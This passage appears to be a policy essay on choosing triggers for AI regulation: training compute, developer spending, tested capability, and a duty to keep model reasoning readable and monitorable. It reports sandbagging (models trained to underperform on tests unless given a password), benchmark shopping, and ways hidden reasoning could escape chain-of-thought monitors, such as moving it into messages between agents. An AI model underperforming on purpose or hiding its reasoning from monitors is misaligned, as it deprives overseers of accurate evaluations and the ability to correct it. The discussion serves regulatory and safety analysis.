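Caputo (2025) explains that regulators liked compute triggers because they could track which companies were buying the hardware, roughly predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, and keep the burden on large firms. Compute triggers also give developers no reason to drop text output, because a training run uses the same number of operations whatever the model produces. A chatbot, a browser agent's underlying model, a video generator and a robot controller would all face the same threshold, although today's robot models would mostly fall far below it.

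OpenAI's 2026 findings on the effects of better pretraining suggest that Caputo overstated the evidence that progress from ever-larger pretraining was ending. But training is no longer the only way to increase capability. OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, do better on many problems when they use more computation at run time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at maths and coding while almost certainly staying below California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A threshold on training compute gives a developer a reason to train less and use more computation on each answer, or to run hundreds of small models together.

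Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating the student's training data took 10²⁴, and training the student took 4 × 10²⁴. The student is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, but above it if all three steps count, because the total is 3.5 × 10²⁵.

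*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, because narrower rules would let developers leave out much of their work. It would exclude openly available resources, so a law based on it would have to stop a developer from publishing its own teacher model and then leaving it out of the count.

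Some counting problems have no obvious solution. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. Looping creates a smaller problem, because the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, assumes that the network uses each parameter once. For ByteDance's Ouro, which runs its layers four times, the rule would give only about a quarter of the true compute.

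### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Some AI dangers also arise outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent and the other can supply knowledge about pathogens.

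Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and before major decisions likely to add to them. Company-level rules suit hidden capability well because a developer remains covered even if it changes its models' outputs.

The law would treat the four example systems differently depending on who made them. It would cover a chatbot from a leading laboratory but not an equally good one from a start-up. The sample clause defines the research as aiming at "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a robot company that spent $2 billion on controllers might still object that folding towels isn't an intellectual task, which would make the form of the output matter again.

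The obvious way for a firm to avoid a spending threshold is to split. A company that spends $1.5 billion could become two that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle this problem in other fields. Banking rules take common control into account, and labour law can treat related businesses as one enterprise. They add that a split would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. That seems right, but their sample clause doesn't combine the spending of related companies, and it would be safer to add wording that does.

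A company could avoid a spending threshold by changing when it spends. If it planned to spend $1.1 billion one year and $700 million the next, it could delay $200 million until January and spend $900 million in both years. Using a three-year average would make this harder.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a spending trigger would miss many of those models' developers, and they don't claim to have a good answer.

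The executive branch is considering a related design, a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, a term that would still have to be defined, and a government supervisor would oversee it. Such a body might update technical rules faster than a legislature, but critics fear that the industry would capture it.

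### Tested capability

Lawmakers who care about what a model can do could test that directly. The AI Act already lets officials use benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Commission says it may also use them in future to decide which models are general-purpose.

Developers would then have a reason to do badly on tests. Yew and colleagues describe "benchmark shopping", in which a company reports only the tests that make its model look weak. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to underperform on a test unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen similarly built cars that cut their emissions only during tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers will investigate less if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, at a time when the public relies on them for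 most of what it knows about such abilities.

Independent testers, which Yew and colleagues recommend, would help with the cheating but would still face the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe. A tool that screens job applicants has a defined task, so testers can measure its performance and repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no such task, and its results can change a great deal with the prompt or later training.

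Rules based on capability can also end up depending on output type, because most tests are written questions that need written answers. Testers can give a chemistry exam to a chatbot or to the language model inside a browser agent, but a robot controller that emits only motor commands would score zero, whatever its network had learned about chemistry. Testers would have to give it physical tasks or train a text output onto it. Training a text output requires access to the model's internals, so a capability law that covers systems without text output should require developers to provide that access.

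### A duty to keep reasoning readable

None of these triggers does much to preserve written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and wants developers, other things being equal, to prefer designs in which a model must write out long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by inspecting a network's internals.

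Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, national laws and international agreements. Which is needed depends on what they call the monitorability tax, meaning what a developer gives up by keeping reasoning readable. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement among companies might hold. If silent reasoning were ten times as efficient, each company would face great pressure to break the agreement, and a national law might only give foreign rivals the advantage.

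The forum post *Linguistic Imperialism in AI* argues that nobody can formalise a ban on unreadable reasoning, because a model can write a tidy explanation and do its real thinking elsewhere. This is a good argument against a law that requires honest reasoning, but a weaker one against a law that restricts the network's design to limit how much thinking a model can do between written steps.

Researchers call that limit opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. If we simplify by counting only layers, a 40-layer model that writes a token after every pass has a depth of 40. If it feeds its latent representation back ten times before writing anything, it makes 11 passes, and the depth is 40 × 11 = 440.

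Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report this depth for all their near-frontier models, including prototypes they use only in-house. Outsiders could verify the reports without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The proposal also asks for regular tests of whether a model can learn to misbehave without revealing the misbehavior in its written reasoning.

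The proposal is a request for disclosure, and a legal limit on depth would create distortions. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their internal memory, which might allow a lot of unreadable communication while barely increasing the measured depth. A limit would therefore reward developers for moving hidden reasoning from one model into messages between several. It would also miss models that get better at thinking within the same depth, which is why the proposal suggests measuring how well models solve problems without writing anything down.

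The Frontier Model Forum stops short of recommending that developers publish the reasoning itself, because they could feel pressure to clean it up for the public. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead proposes publishing four indicators, which cover whether the reasoning is natural, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

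A duty modelled on Redwood Research's proposal would cover the models behind leading chatbots and browser agents. It would be especially useful for browser agents, whose written reasoning may be the only record of why they clicked on something. The proposal excludes specialised image generators, and presumably video generators. It describes general-purpose models as ones that can do things like maths, coding and writing, so a robot controller that plans in latent representations would probably be excluded too.

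### Matching the trigger to the duty

Marking duties need a trigger based on what people perceive. The EU's list fits that fairly well, and would fit better if the regulator could add new formats and public actions such as likes. Compute and spending are poor triggers because a cheap model can produce a convincing fake. Small firms have a better case for simpler paperwork than for an exemption from marking. An anti-avoidance clause could deal with tricks like the 190-token messages.

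Duties about dangerous capability should apply whatever form a model's output takes. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly mention a trigger that combines spending and compute. A law could cover any developer that spends $1 billion a year or has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would have to be under both limits to escape the law, and switching away from text output would not help with either. Tests and reports on readable reasoning could then determine how much scrutiny each developer gets. They work better for this purpose than as triggers, because a developer the law already covers has less to gain by failing a test on purpose.

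This combination would still leave out a small company that builds a browser agent on somebody else's model. If lawmakers want that company to keep records of how its agent spends customers' money, they need a use trigger that covers any AI system making payments.
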